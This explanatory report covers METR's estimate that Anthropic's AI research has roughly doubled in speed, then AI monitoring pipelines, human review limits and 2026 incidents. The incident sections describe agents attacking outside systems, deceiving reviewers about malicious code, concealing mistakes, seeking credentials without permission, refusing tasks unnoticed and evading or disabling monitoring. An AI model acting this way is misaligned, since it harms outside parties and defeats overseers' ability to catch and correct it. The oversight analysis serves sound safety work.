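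METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Its staff disagreed somewhat, and the estimate is the view of most people who worked on the project.

The main published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, this means Anthropic's models gained about as much on benchmarks in the past year as they had between October 2023 and October 2025.

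The case that Anthropic's progress has sped up depends largely on models that the public cannot use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October. thezvi notes that with public models alone, a sceptic could argue that Anthropic made one big jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise progressed at its old rate. The internal models make that argument harder to defend because they show progress continuing at the faster rate after the jump.

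The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the jump still accounts for part of the result. Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off gain in ability. Once he allows for that, he gets an acceleration of about 1.4 times. Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, calls this the strongest objection she has seen. But she also reports a reply from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who points out that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part of the analysis that Anthropic allowed it to publish.

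METR repeated the calculation with different statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and got results between 1.1 and 2.9, most of them close to 2. The estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. This could be because Anthropic had been catching up with its rivals from an unusually slow start. It could also be because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do, which leaves its scores more room to rise as the models improve. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the result on public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced that it was right.

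The choice of baseline could also account for part of the later speed-up. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, before Anthropic or anyone else had released a reasoning model, so it covers a mix of reasoning and other models, while the later period has only reasoning models. In an analysis of public data from 2023 onwards, Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI progress had sped up, apparently because of reasoning models, which had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The switch to reasoning models is less likely to explain why the line became steeper in October 2025, about a year after the first ones appeared.

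METR says its estimate may be too high because AECI focuses on tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually low. It says the estimate may also be too low, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and because AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects. Rodriguez gives mathematics as an example, where benchmark scores have not started rising much faster even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

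### Why METR credits AI with most of the speed-up

Anthropic uses more computing power every year, as it did before October 2025, so training compute could explain a faster rate of progress only if its growth had sped up. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute in many areas and is confident that training compute was not the cause. This partly answers the objection that Anthropic's gains came simply from using more chips, but METR's published statement covers only training compute, not the computing power researchers use for smaller experiments.

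The finding also implies that the rest of the research sped up by more than a factor of two. In the example from Anthropic's safety policy, two normal years bring an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only triples in a year, achieving that gain in one year would require a 27-fold gain from algorithms, which would take three years at the normal threefold rate. METR had regarded a marked acceleration as unlikely partly because it would take a large increase in something other than computing power.

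Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez reports that they can't account for how long it has lasted. METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, and describes the estimate as substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, its pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times what it was before.

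One reason to credit AI is that the line turns upwards at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. However, METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, so the upturn is weak evidence that AI contributed. The faster rate continued over the following year, which is stronger evidence.

Anthropic's staff also told METR that AI had greatly sped up their work. One researcher credited some of the company's best new lines of work to colleagues being able to "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks." AI could speed up research in this way without having good research judgement. If each idea has a 5 percent chance of working, testing ten instead of one raises the chance that at least one works from 5 percent to about 40 percent, even if Claude can't tell in advance which it will be.

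For now, most of the speed-up comes from AI that assists people. METR heard that contributions AI makes entirely by itself are still minor, but saw some signs that they will soon matter more. Rodriguez says researchers have seen early examples of such contributions in several parts of the training process.

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Their agreement allowed METR to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence, but not to restore it. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who responded to the report, said that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and could show others how to go faster, ETV Bharat reports. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

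Outsiders can therefore test the benchmark estimate but not the evidence that METR considers stronger. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Even full access left the question unresolved, because much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

### The companies' own figures

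On Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, the share of work that Claude leads (AL4) rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, AI was at least a collaborator (AL3) in more than 90 percent of the work.

The rise from 1 to 26 percent probably overstates how suddenly Claude improved. The figure counts only work on which Claude reaches AL4, so many tasks could have been just below that level in February and crossed it after a modest improvement. For the same reason, the figure could rise quickly for a while and then stall if the remaining tasks are much harder. Anthropic also acknowledges that the field has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries its own risk.

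The index also does not measure speed. If Claude leads a quarter of the work but people take as long as before on the rest, Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup to a third. METR's much higher estimate is possible because Claude also speeds up the work that people still lead.

Anthropic reports that in one week of July, about 6 percent of its computing power for AI R&D went to safety work. For R&D that AI carried out, the share was about 12 percent. Anthropic calls both figures conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on computing power. Even so, its agents would have used most of their computing power for other purposes.

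OpenAI's *Research Acceleration* and related figures from September 2026 come closer to measuring how much people still have to do, because OpenAI records how often people step in. They did so in over half of its agents' longer successful tasks. An intervention can be anything from a one-line correction to a change of plan, so this measure is also rough. The Indian Express reports that by November OpenAI was describing itself as "making strong progress" towards the automated researcher it wants by March 2028. METR's estimate of the speed-up covers only Anthropic, and it is still unclear whether OpenAI has accelerated by a similar amount.

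### Lines of code

Claude writes more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code, as The Decoder reported, but that number mainly describes who writes the code rather than how much is produced. Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. This comes closer to measuring output, but it is still far from an eightfold increase in research.

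Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate what the eightfold increase means for a researcher's total output. He assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025 and applied several standard economic models. In all of them, coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Kwa presents the assumptions and the conclusion as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. Claude checked his mathematics, but no other person did.

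A simplified calculation shows why the answer is so much lower than eight. Suppose a researcher spends a share *a* of their time on code and the rest on reading, planning and interpreting results. If code can partly take the place of this other work, economists might write research output *R* in terms of code *C* and other work *T* as

*R* = *C*^*a* × *T*^(1 − *a*).

Eight times as much code then multiplies research output by 8^*a*. If instead every experiment needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding can multiply output by at most 1/(1 − *a*), and the amount of code can grow by at most the same factor.

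| Time spent on code before AI | Research output if code can partly replace other work | Highest possible output if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 2.8 times | 2 times |
| 75% | 4.8 times | 4 times |

If the ratio of code to other work stayed fixed, a researcher who used to spend half their time on code could at most double their code output. An eightfold increase suggests that people at Anthropic now write code they would not have bothered with before, such as extra tests, small tools and quick trials of unlikely ideas. Some of this code is useful, but on average it is probably worth less than the code they would have written anyway.

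The result also depends on Kwa's assumption about quality. If Claude needs twice as many lines as a person to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold. A researcher who spent half their time on code would then be 2 times as productive instead of 2.8 times.

### Self-reported productivity

Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model said they were, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The numbers come from informal Slack polls and interviews.

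If these reports were accurate, almost all of the gain would be lost between the individual researcher and the company, since METR thinks the company is progressing about twice as fast. Some of it probably is lost while researchers wait for chips and for other people. But such reports are also unreliable. In its survey about the use of AI around March 2026, METR (2026) warns that people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately. Respondents have to imagine how long the same work would have taken without AI, including work they would never have attempted.

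In its survey, METR asks separately about gains in speed and gains in value, which can differ greatly. Suppose an engineer uses Claude to build a chart of training results in ten minutes instead of two hours. The engineer worked 12 times as fast, but if the chart wasn't important enough for anyone to spend two hours on it, the gain in value is much smaller.

METR had raised similar problems in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report. It said that the questions in the staff survey were not detailed enough, and that its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also criticised Anthropic's reasoning around the survey for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it, which is close to what METR reported six months later. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*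 notes that Anthropic showed the reviewers a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. The risk report itself relied heavily on evidence that the public could not see.

A randomised trial can measure how much AI speeds up work without relying on people's guesses. METR (2026) began one in August 2025 with 57 software developers, ten of whom had taken part in an earlier study. The developers described each task in advance, and METR then randomly assigned whether they could use AI for it. METR could then compare how long the two groups of tasks took. But the trial became harder to interpret as AI use spread. Developers who depend on agents have a reason to leave out tasks they would hate to do without AI, and AI helps most on those tasks. A trial of individual tasks also can't measure the benefit of running many agents at once.

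So the most direct method works worst where AI is most useful. This is a reason to give weight to METR's use of benchmark trends, which are biased towards checkable tasks but don't require anyone to imagine working without AI.

### Research judgement

A model that codes well may still be poor at choosing what to try next. Anthropic tested this by going back to points in real research projects and comparing Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's. Claude's choice was better in 64 percent of the 129 cases that Anthropic selected because the researcher had made a mistake, but in only about 20 percent of the 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well.

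The 64 percent figure looks impressive on its own, but the selection favours Claude. When somebody has taken a wrong turn, many alternatives are better, including some that a mediocre adviser would suggest. How often Claude would do better overall depends on how often people go wrong. If they erred in a share *e* of all cases, and the two samples were typical, Claude would be better in

0.64*e* + 0.20(1 − *e*)

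of them. With errors in 10 percent of cases, that comes to 24 percent, and with errors in 30 percent of cases it comes to 33 percent. Claude would have the better choice more than half the time only if people went wrong in over two thirds of cases.

Claude's advice could still be valuable if researchers knew when to follow it. A person who compares Claude's suggestion with their own idea and usually recognises the better one will do better than either would alone. This takes enough judgement to compare the two, and people may lose that judgement if they stop making such choices themselves.

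Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on two whole projects instead of single decisions, and the original researchers rejected both results. Two projects are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the researchers may have been harsh on work that departed from their own approach. But they knew the questions well, and the outcome fits what METR heard at Anthropic, where AI contributes most as an assistant.

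METR's estimate and these tests measure different things, so both can be right. A model scores well on AECI by solving problems that somebody has already specified. Anthropic could double its pace on such problems while people still chose most of the research directions. METR says it is less certain how the acceleration carries over to broader and less well-specified work, and that work includes much of the judgement that oversight depends on.

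### Whether the loop sustains itself

A doubling of speed need not lead to an intelligence explosion, because progress could settle at the new rate or slow down again once researchers have used up the easier gains. METR looked for limits on algorithms, data, training compute and computing power for experiments, and saw none that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It sees a significant risk that progress will accelerate further. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, which makes this one of its least certain conclusions. It is also one of the hardest to check, because Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis.

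The growth model that Chan, Winter and colleagues used can show what a self-sustaining loop would require while people still do part of the research. Suppose that improving AI software by 1 percent increases the effective amount of research labour by ε percent. With full automation, ε is 1. In general, the growth rate of software quality *A* is proportional to

*A*^(λε − β),

so progress keeps accelerating only if ε is greater than β/λ. With their average values of 1.01 for β and 1.40 for λ, the threshold is about 0.72. Each doubling of software quality would have to increase effective research labour by at least 65 percent.

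Nobody knows whether Anthropic meets this condition, because it depends on productivity gains that are hard to measure. Staff reported a productivity gain from the newest internal model twice as large as the gain from Mythos 5. If that were accurate, the condition would hold as long as software quality had risen less than about 2.6-fold between the two models. If productivity had really increased by only 25 percent, the limit would be about 1.4-fold. The model behind this condition also leaves out growth in staff and computing power, which can speed up progress for years without a self-sustaining loop.

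Naam's estimate that the loop is five to ten times too weak predates METR's report, whose findings are some evidence against the high end of his range. They don't refute his estimate, because Anthropic may have had a large one-time gain as its researchers learned to use agents. A second gain of the same size would require AI to take over work it still does badly, such as choosing research directions.

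### Anthropic's own threshold

Under Anthropic's safety policy, making two years of AI progress in one year is a threshold for stronger safeguards. In its August risk report, the company publicly said that progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in the version METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private numbers. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", although most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

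After the November report, Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her own reading of her colleagues' findings, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Her reading is reasonable, but others are possible because the policy compares current progress with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. If METR's guess about AI's share is right, that rate is now about 1.2 times the old one, so progress at twice the old rate would be only about 1.7 times as fast as progress without AI. METR's estimate is also uncertain enough that Anthropic could be on either side of the threshold.

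On 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 9 November, it published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet it. The next day, in an amended filing with the US securities regulator, it announced that the company had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that these statements are compatible because the policy also applies when Anthropic expects a doubling, and the company based its decision on future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

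A company has good reason to act on forecasts, because benchmark scores reflect research that has already taken place and waiting for them means acting late. In its 2 November filing, Anthropic admitted that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it happened. But a decision based on forecasts is harder for outsiders to assess, and Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's report. Zinner notes that the filing does not identify the models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. Anthropic says it is still evaluating the implications.

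### How forecasts changed

METR's report surprised several people who study AI risk. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He said he had been seriously wrong and that the report made superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely to him. Shlegeris, who leads Redwood, now thinks there is about a one in three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within the next year. If they do, he thinks AI systems will probably take over.

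Some people compared the finding with *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI research accelerates until people lose control. *AI 2027* puts a speed-up of the size METR found in early 2027, and Rodriguez concludes that events may be a few months ahead of that schedule. The finding matches only an early stage of the scenario, and progress could follow a similar path for a while without reaching superintelligence.

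Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolated Anthropic's automation index. He expects Claude to lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and thinks nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. His extrapolation uses only a few months of data, and the index could flatten if the remaining work requires much better judgement.

The blogger thezvi changed his forecast only slightly because he had already expected roughly this result. He thought Anthropic's earlier figures supported a similar conclusion. About six weeks before METR published, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

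## Monitoring and human review of AI agents' work

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. The company can't assign a person to watch each agent, so AI monitors do most of the watching, and people see a very small selection of what the monitors find. Whether people can correct the agents' work therefore depends on which findings reach them, whether they understand those findings, and whether they act in time.

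### From an agent's action to a person's decision

An online monitor checks an AI agent's actions before they take effect and can block them, for example if an agent preparing a training run tries to change a file outside its task. According to Mint, every action on Anthropic's main platform goes through such a check, usually within seconds. In August the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total.

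If the online monitor lets the change through, an offline monitor may still catch it later by reading the agent's transcript, a record of what the agent wrote and did. The offline monitor can pick up problems that develop slowly or involve several agents, and it flags suspicious transcripts. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flagged cases, and people read the highest-priority ones. A reviewer who finds a real problem still has to arrange a remedy, such as stopping the agent, withdrawing its access and repairing whatever it changed.

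Monitoring and review can miss a fault at any stage. Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used platform, and OpenAI monitors "most" of its deployments rather than all. Monitors may share blind spots with the agents they check, and Pistillo and colleagues note that some of OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring switched off. Summaries can also omit important details, and Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps".

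After a monitor blocks an action, the agent can still look for another way to do the same thing. A stricter monitor could stop the whole run at the first suspicious action, but the company would then lose work with every false alarm.

### How much people read

Anthropic's offline monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Business Today gives the rate as one or two in every thousand, which implies a total of roughly 50 to 100 million transcripts a week.

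| Stage | Transcripts a week | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Agents produce | 50 to 100 million | 100% |
| The offline monitor flags | About 100,000 | 0.1 to 0.2% |
| People read | About 50 | 0.00005 to 0.0001% |

People read about one in 2,000 of Anthropic's flagged transcripts, and one in every one or two million of all its transcripts. OpenAI's published figures imply that it escalates between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its internal coding transcripts for review. That is at least ten times Anthropic's share, though the two companies may not count transcripts in the same way.

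Reading a small share of transcripts can be enough if the automated monitors choose them well. The monitors ranked these 50 as the most serious, so reading them is far more useful than reading 50 at random. But staff learn little from them about the millions of transcripts that were not flagged. If staff read 50 random unflagged transcripts and found nothing wrong, they could be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 6 percent of the rest had a problem. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one in a million had a problem, they would have to read about 3 million and find none. For rare faults, people have to rely on the monitors or test the monitors in other ways.

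Pistillo and colleagues also consider emergencies. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reading 50 transcripts a week, the review would take 100 weeks.

The backlog in this calculation would build up only if people had to read every flag themselves, perhaps because they no longer trusted the automated filter. In a normal week the monitor produces 100,000 flags, 20 times as many as in the calculation, and AI systems deal with nearly all of them. The calculation also uses the 50 flags a week that Anthropic's staff currently read, and they may be able to read many more. If each transcript took an hour, 50 people working 40 hours a week could read 5,000 in two and a half weeks, though that is still a long time if the company leaves the agents running. Pistillo and colleagues accept that reviewers could speed up but think it unclear whether they could keep pace with a severe incident.

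### Too much output to check

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes how quickly agents can get ahead of the people who direct them. The two Purdue University researchers gave groups of off-the-shelf coding agents a subject, access to the literature and computing tools, and an instruction to make useful progress without stopping, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science.

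Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that a full review would take them months. They have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked, but they can't vouch for the rest. They think extra referees can't replace their own review, because scientific publishing relies on authors checking their own work first. A company's code review has the same weakness if engineers submit agent-written changes they haven't read.

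Everyday use of AI also creates checking work. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Of the scientists who saved time with AI, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

Computers can take over some of the checking. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents spent 88 hours on a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. They generated 130 billion tokens, which Pistillo and colleagues equate to 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time reading. Putting the proof into a form that a computer could check, and checking it, took another 17 hours. Mathematicians then had to confirm that the formal statement matched the mathematical claim, and they had not finished when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote. Many important results in AI research can't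 be checked this way, because nobody can state "this training change made the model less honest" as a theorem.

Bodkin and colleagues found signs that code review was under strain in leading open-source AI projects. The projects produced more code, while people wrote fewer review comments per line, and far fewer on code from automated accounts. A reviewer can read carefully without commenting, so comments are only a rough measure of attention.

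### Too little understanding

A company could deal with excess volume by hiring reviewers or running fewer agents, but neither would help if the reviewers couldn't follow the work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that using AI agents erodes the skills people need to oversee them. They build on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who called this the irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice but still has to step in when the machine fails, which tends to happen in the hardest cases.

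Mitchell and colleagues think the design of current agents makes their work harder to review. An agent's record mixes plans, reasoning, calls to other software and messages between components, and it grows faster than a person can read. A reviewer may be unable to find out even why the agent abandoned its plan.

Even experienced developers take shortcuts when reviewing agents' work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time when an agent behaves well, but they fail when it departs from its plan or tampers with a test, which is when review matters most.

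Much of the evidence for lost skill comes from fields other than AI research. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors about 55 percent of the time when an automated system misled them, even though they had the information to catch the mistake. Such studies show that trained people can fail to check a machine they trust, but not how quickly an AI researcher who delegates coding loses the ability to judge code.

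The evidence about human review at AI companies is mostly testimony. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who says that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Anthropic warned in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that teams might "accept code changes they don't fully understand".

Companies are also moving towards a way of working that gives people less practice. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has described a series of steps in adopting AI and placed Anthropic on the third, where people intervene only when something unusual happens. On the fourth step, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once and Claude starts most of them. Someone who intervenes under these conditions has to quickly understand a problem in work they haven't been following.

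### Approval without judgement

A reviewer can have enough time and knowledge and still approve bad work. Agents often ask their users for permission to continue, and users who have approved many harmless requests stop reading them closely. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue. They also describe how people tend to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, and how they agree with an AI system more often if they see its answer before forming their own.

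*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), which Anthropic published, studied how AI agents shape experts' judgement calls in research. In its trial, 86 percent of the time, people chose the option their agent secretly favoured.

Pistillo and colleagues, who cite the trial, do not say how often participants would have picked the same option with a neutral agent, or with no agent at all. Let *b* be that rate, and suppose that a share *s* of people simply follow the agent while everyone else chooses as usual. Then

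0.86 = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *b*, so *s* = (0.86 − *b*)/(1 − *b*).

The share of people who followed the agent would be 72 percent if they would have picked the option half the time anyway, but only 30 percent if they would have picked it 80 percent of the time. The agent's influence could therefore have been very strong or moderate. Even a moderate influence would matter if people were deciding whether to start a large training run.

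Reviewers may also face an agent that is trying to deceive them. Semafor reports on a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos wrote malicious code and used fake accounts to urge a developer to add it to a project. It then falsely told people that the code was an innocent mistake. The testers had asked for offensive hacking, so the case doesn't show how often an agent would do this in ordinary work. But code review often relies on the explanation that comes with a change, and reviewers who are tired or unfamiliar with the code have little else to judge it by.

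Poor review could also affect later models. Mitchell and colleagues point to a possible feedback loop, since companies commonly train models on human feedback. If a company used its staff's approvals as training data, every bad change they had approved without reading would train the next model to treat such work as acceptable.

### What the 2026 incidents show about detection

AI companies have disclosed enough incidents in 2026 to compare how they came to light.

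| Incident | How the company found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| January: a Claude model attacks an outside machine during a test | Staff were gathering transcripts to share with METR | About seven months |
| April: the first of three more Claude attacks during tests | Staff searched old transcripts after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure | About three months |
| July: OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | OpenAI traced the attack to its agents after Hugging Face had made it public | About a week |
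| September: an OpenAI agent reaches an outside chatbot | OpenAI's monitor flagged it | 15 minutes |

Only the September incident came to light through the company's own monitoring. In the Hugging Face case, Gusev and Bernal Neira recount that agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised board since 8 July. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company discovered it on 20 July, too late to interrupt the attack.

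In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, complains that nothing in the company's account suggests its own systems would have caught the attacks that began in April. Anthropic started its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure, which supports the complaint. In one of these cases, Claude Mythos 5 correctly wrote that publishing a software package would be a real attack if the environment was real, but then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. A person who read that passage at the time would have had good reason to intervene.

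The failure seems to have happened at least partly because monitoring didn't cover all of the agents' work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. It also paused some training until it could add monitoring or review the work by hand. A company can fix a gap in coverage fairly easily once it knows about it, but it would be harder to fix a monitor that had read the transcripts and failed to flag the problem.

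After discovering the January attack, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out the 9.2 million, or about 2 percent, that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again, which is good evidence that a company can search an archive this large once it knows what to look for. It is weaker evidence that a company can find faults that leave no such sign. The search also relied on Claude to judge the behaviour of other Claude models.

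In the September incident, OpenAI noticed the problem quickly but took another two and a half hours to stop the run after a person had begun to look. That period made up almost 90 percent of the delay. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI expects its staff to dismiss a flag or pause the agent within 30 minutes, so the response took about five times as long as intended.

Anthropic's figures imply that each of its agents made about 45 decisions an hour in August. At that rate, one agent would make more than 110 decisions in the two and a half hours before anyone stopped it, and a group of 1,200 would make about 135,000.

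Less dramatic failures can also go unnoticed. According to a report carried by the investment platform Webull, Anthropic disclosed that Claude agents had refused parts of a task and that the people running them found out only from a manual review three days later. The refusals may have been harmless, but staff were unknowingly relying on incomplete work.

OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September, all from the previous six months. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* lists models that concealed mistakes, made up a citation, sought credentials without permission and uploaded files to the public internet. According to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, OpenAI will now publish such reports regularly. More reporting should make companies easier to compare, but it can't include incidents that nobody has found, so the true average delay before discovery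 is probably longer than the published cases suggest.

### Reading a model's reasoning

The Mythos 5 case shows why written reasoning is useful to a monitor. An action such as publishing a package can look routine even when the text before it reveals that the model suspected it was doing harm. But the text helps only if it reflects what drives the model's actions, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which it did not.

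OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has said that the company can rely less and less on reading agents' reasoning. Suppose that monitoring an agent's actions catches 50 percent of serious faults, and that reading its reasoning independently catches 80 percent. Together they miss 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 percent. If reading the reasoning caught only 40 percent, they would miss 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent, which is three times as many faults even though the monitoring of actions is as good as before.

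Developers try not to score a model's written reasoning during training, so that the model has no reason to hide a bad plan in it. Webull reports that Anthropic failed to do so in at least 2.7 percent of training episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that new controls should bring the figure below 0.1 percent. The percentage doesn't show whether the failure changed how the models reason, which also depends on what the scoring program rewarded.

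The same problem arises with any monitor used during training. If a model lost points whenever a monitor caught it misbehaving, training would favour versions that the monitor didn't catch, possibly including some that still misbehaved. When Anthropic added a monitor to its riskier training environments in August, it modified the monitor to avoid giving the model a reason to evade it. Such a monitor can alert staff, but the company gives up some of the benefit of correcting the model directly.

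Researchers could track any decline in how openly models explain their answers by giving successive models a hint that affects those answers and counting how often their written reasoning mentions it. A drop would be a warning, although a model might mention a harmless hint and still conceal a harmful plan.

### Testing the reviewers

Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring how well review works mainly by the share of planted flaws that both the monitors and the human reviewers miss, because a company can't tell how many faults its reviewers miss by counting the ones they catch.

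Other industries check people's work by planting cases with known answers. The US Transportation Security Administration adds images of fake weapons to airport screeners' live X-ray displays to measure how often they spot them. US medical laboratories must process samples whose results are known to those testing the laboratory, alongside samples from real patients. Apollo Research has planted failures in real agent transcripts to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

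Chan and colleagues suggest a harder test than planting a flaw, in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage an experiment and checks whether its normal oversight detects the sabotage. Unlike a planted flaw, the AI system can adapt to the review.

The test has to cover the whole path, because several fairly good stages can add up to a poor result. Suppose monitors cover 95 percent of agents' work and flag 90 percent of the serious faults they see. The automated filter passes half of those on to people, who recognise 80 percent of them. The company then catches

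0.95 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 34 percent

of serious faults. Perfect human reviewers would raise this only to 43 percent. A filter that passed on 90 percent of real faults would raise it to 62 percent, even with the original reviewers. Anthropic's filter has to reduce 100,000 flags to about 50 cases a week, so this stage deserves as much testing as the monitors.

A good estimate of how often reviewers miss problems would take time. If five of the 50 transcripts that people read each week were tests, a company would need 20 weeks to collect 100 results. If reviewers missed ten of those tests, their true miss rate could be between about 5 and 18 percent. Planting more tests would give an answer sooner, but reviewers would have less time for real cases unless the company hired more people.

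Planted flaws can also test how well managers review agents' proposals. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a company could give managers bad proposals written by agents and measure how many they reject. The company would also have to include good proposals and count how many of them are rejected, because otherwise a manager who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add pauses at important points and to build interfaces that help people regain a sense of what the agent is doing. They want employers to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and preserve their skills. The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without AI, much as pilots must sometimes fly without autopilot. To test whether better design helps, a company could, for example, ask half its reviewers to write down their own judgement before they see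 the agent's recommendation, and compare how many planted flaws the two groups catch.

### Measuring the delay

Pistillo and colleagues also propose measuring the time from an agent's action to an adequate remedy as the sum of three delays: from action to flag, from flag to human review, and from review to remedy. Reporting them separately shows where time is lost. OpenAI's figures for its September incident suggest that time was lost between review and remedy. Anthropic says its staff almost always review a transcript within a week of its creation, which suggests that the delay from flag to review could be much longer there, at least for cases nobody considers urgent.

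When the number of flags rises suddenly, a company might let AI systems handle more of them without human review, which would make the average delay look shorter. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report those cases separately.

A more basic weakness is that the measure leaves out flaws nobody has found. Suppose a company fixes 99 flaws in three hours each and overlooks a hundredth for seven months. Its reported average would be three hours until it found the last one, then about 54 hours. The company can partly correct for this by planting flaws, because it knows when each of those began.

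### Comprehension audits

These tests can show that reviewers miss faults, but not whether the people who directed the research understand it. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test this. The auditors would choose a piece of work, such as a new dataset or a change to the training method. The work might consist of hundreds of code changes or parallel agent runs. Whoever directed it and accepted the results would be accountable for all of it, however much the AI did.

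Staff would explain the work without help from AI, in a meeting much like the oral defence of a doctoral thesis. No single person would have to know everything, but each key aspect would need at least one person who understood it adequately. The auditors would grade the answers. If the team failed, it would have to stop developing that work, and any release that depended on it, until it had corrected the problem. Teams could appeal. After repeated failures, the company would withdraw affected releases and suspend the unit's authority to release its work.

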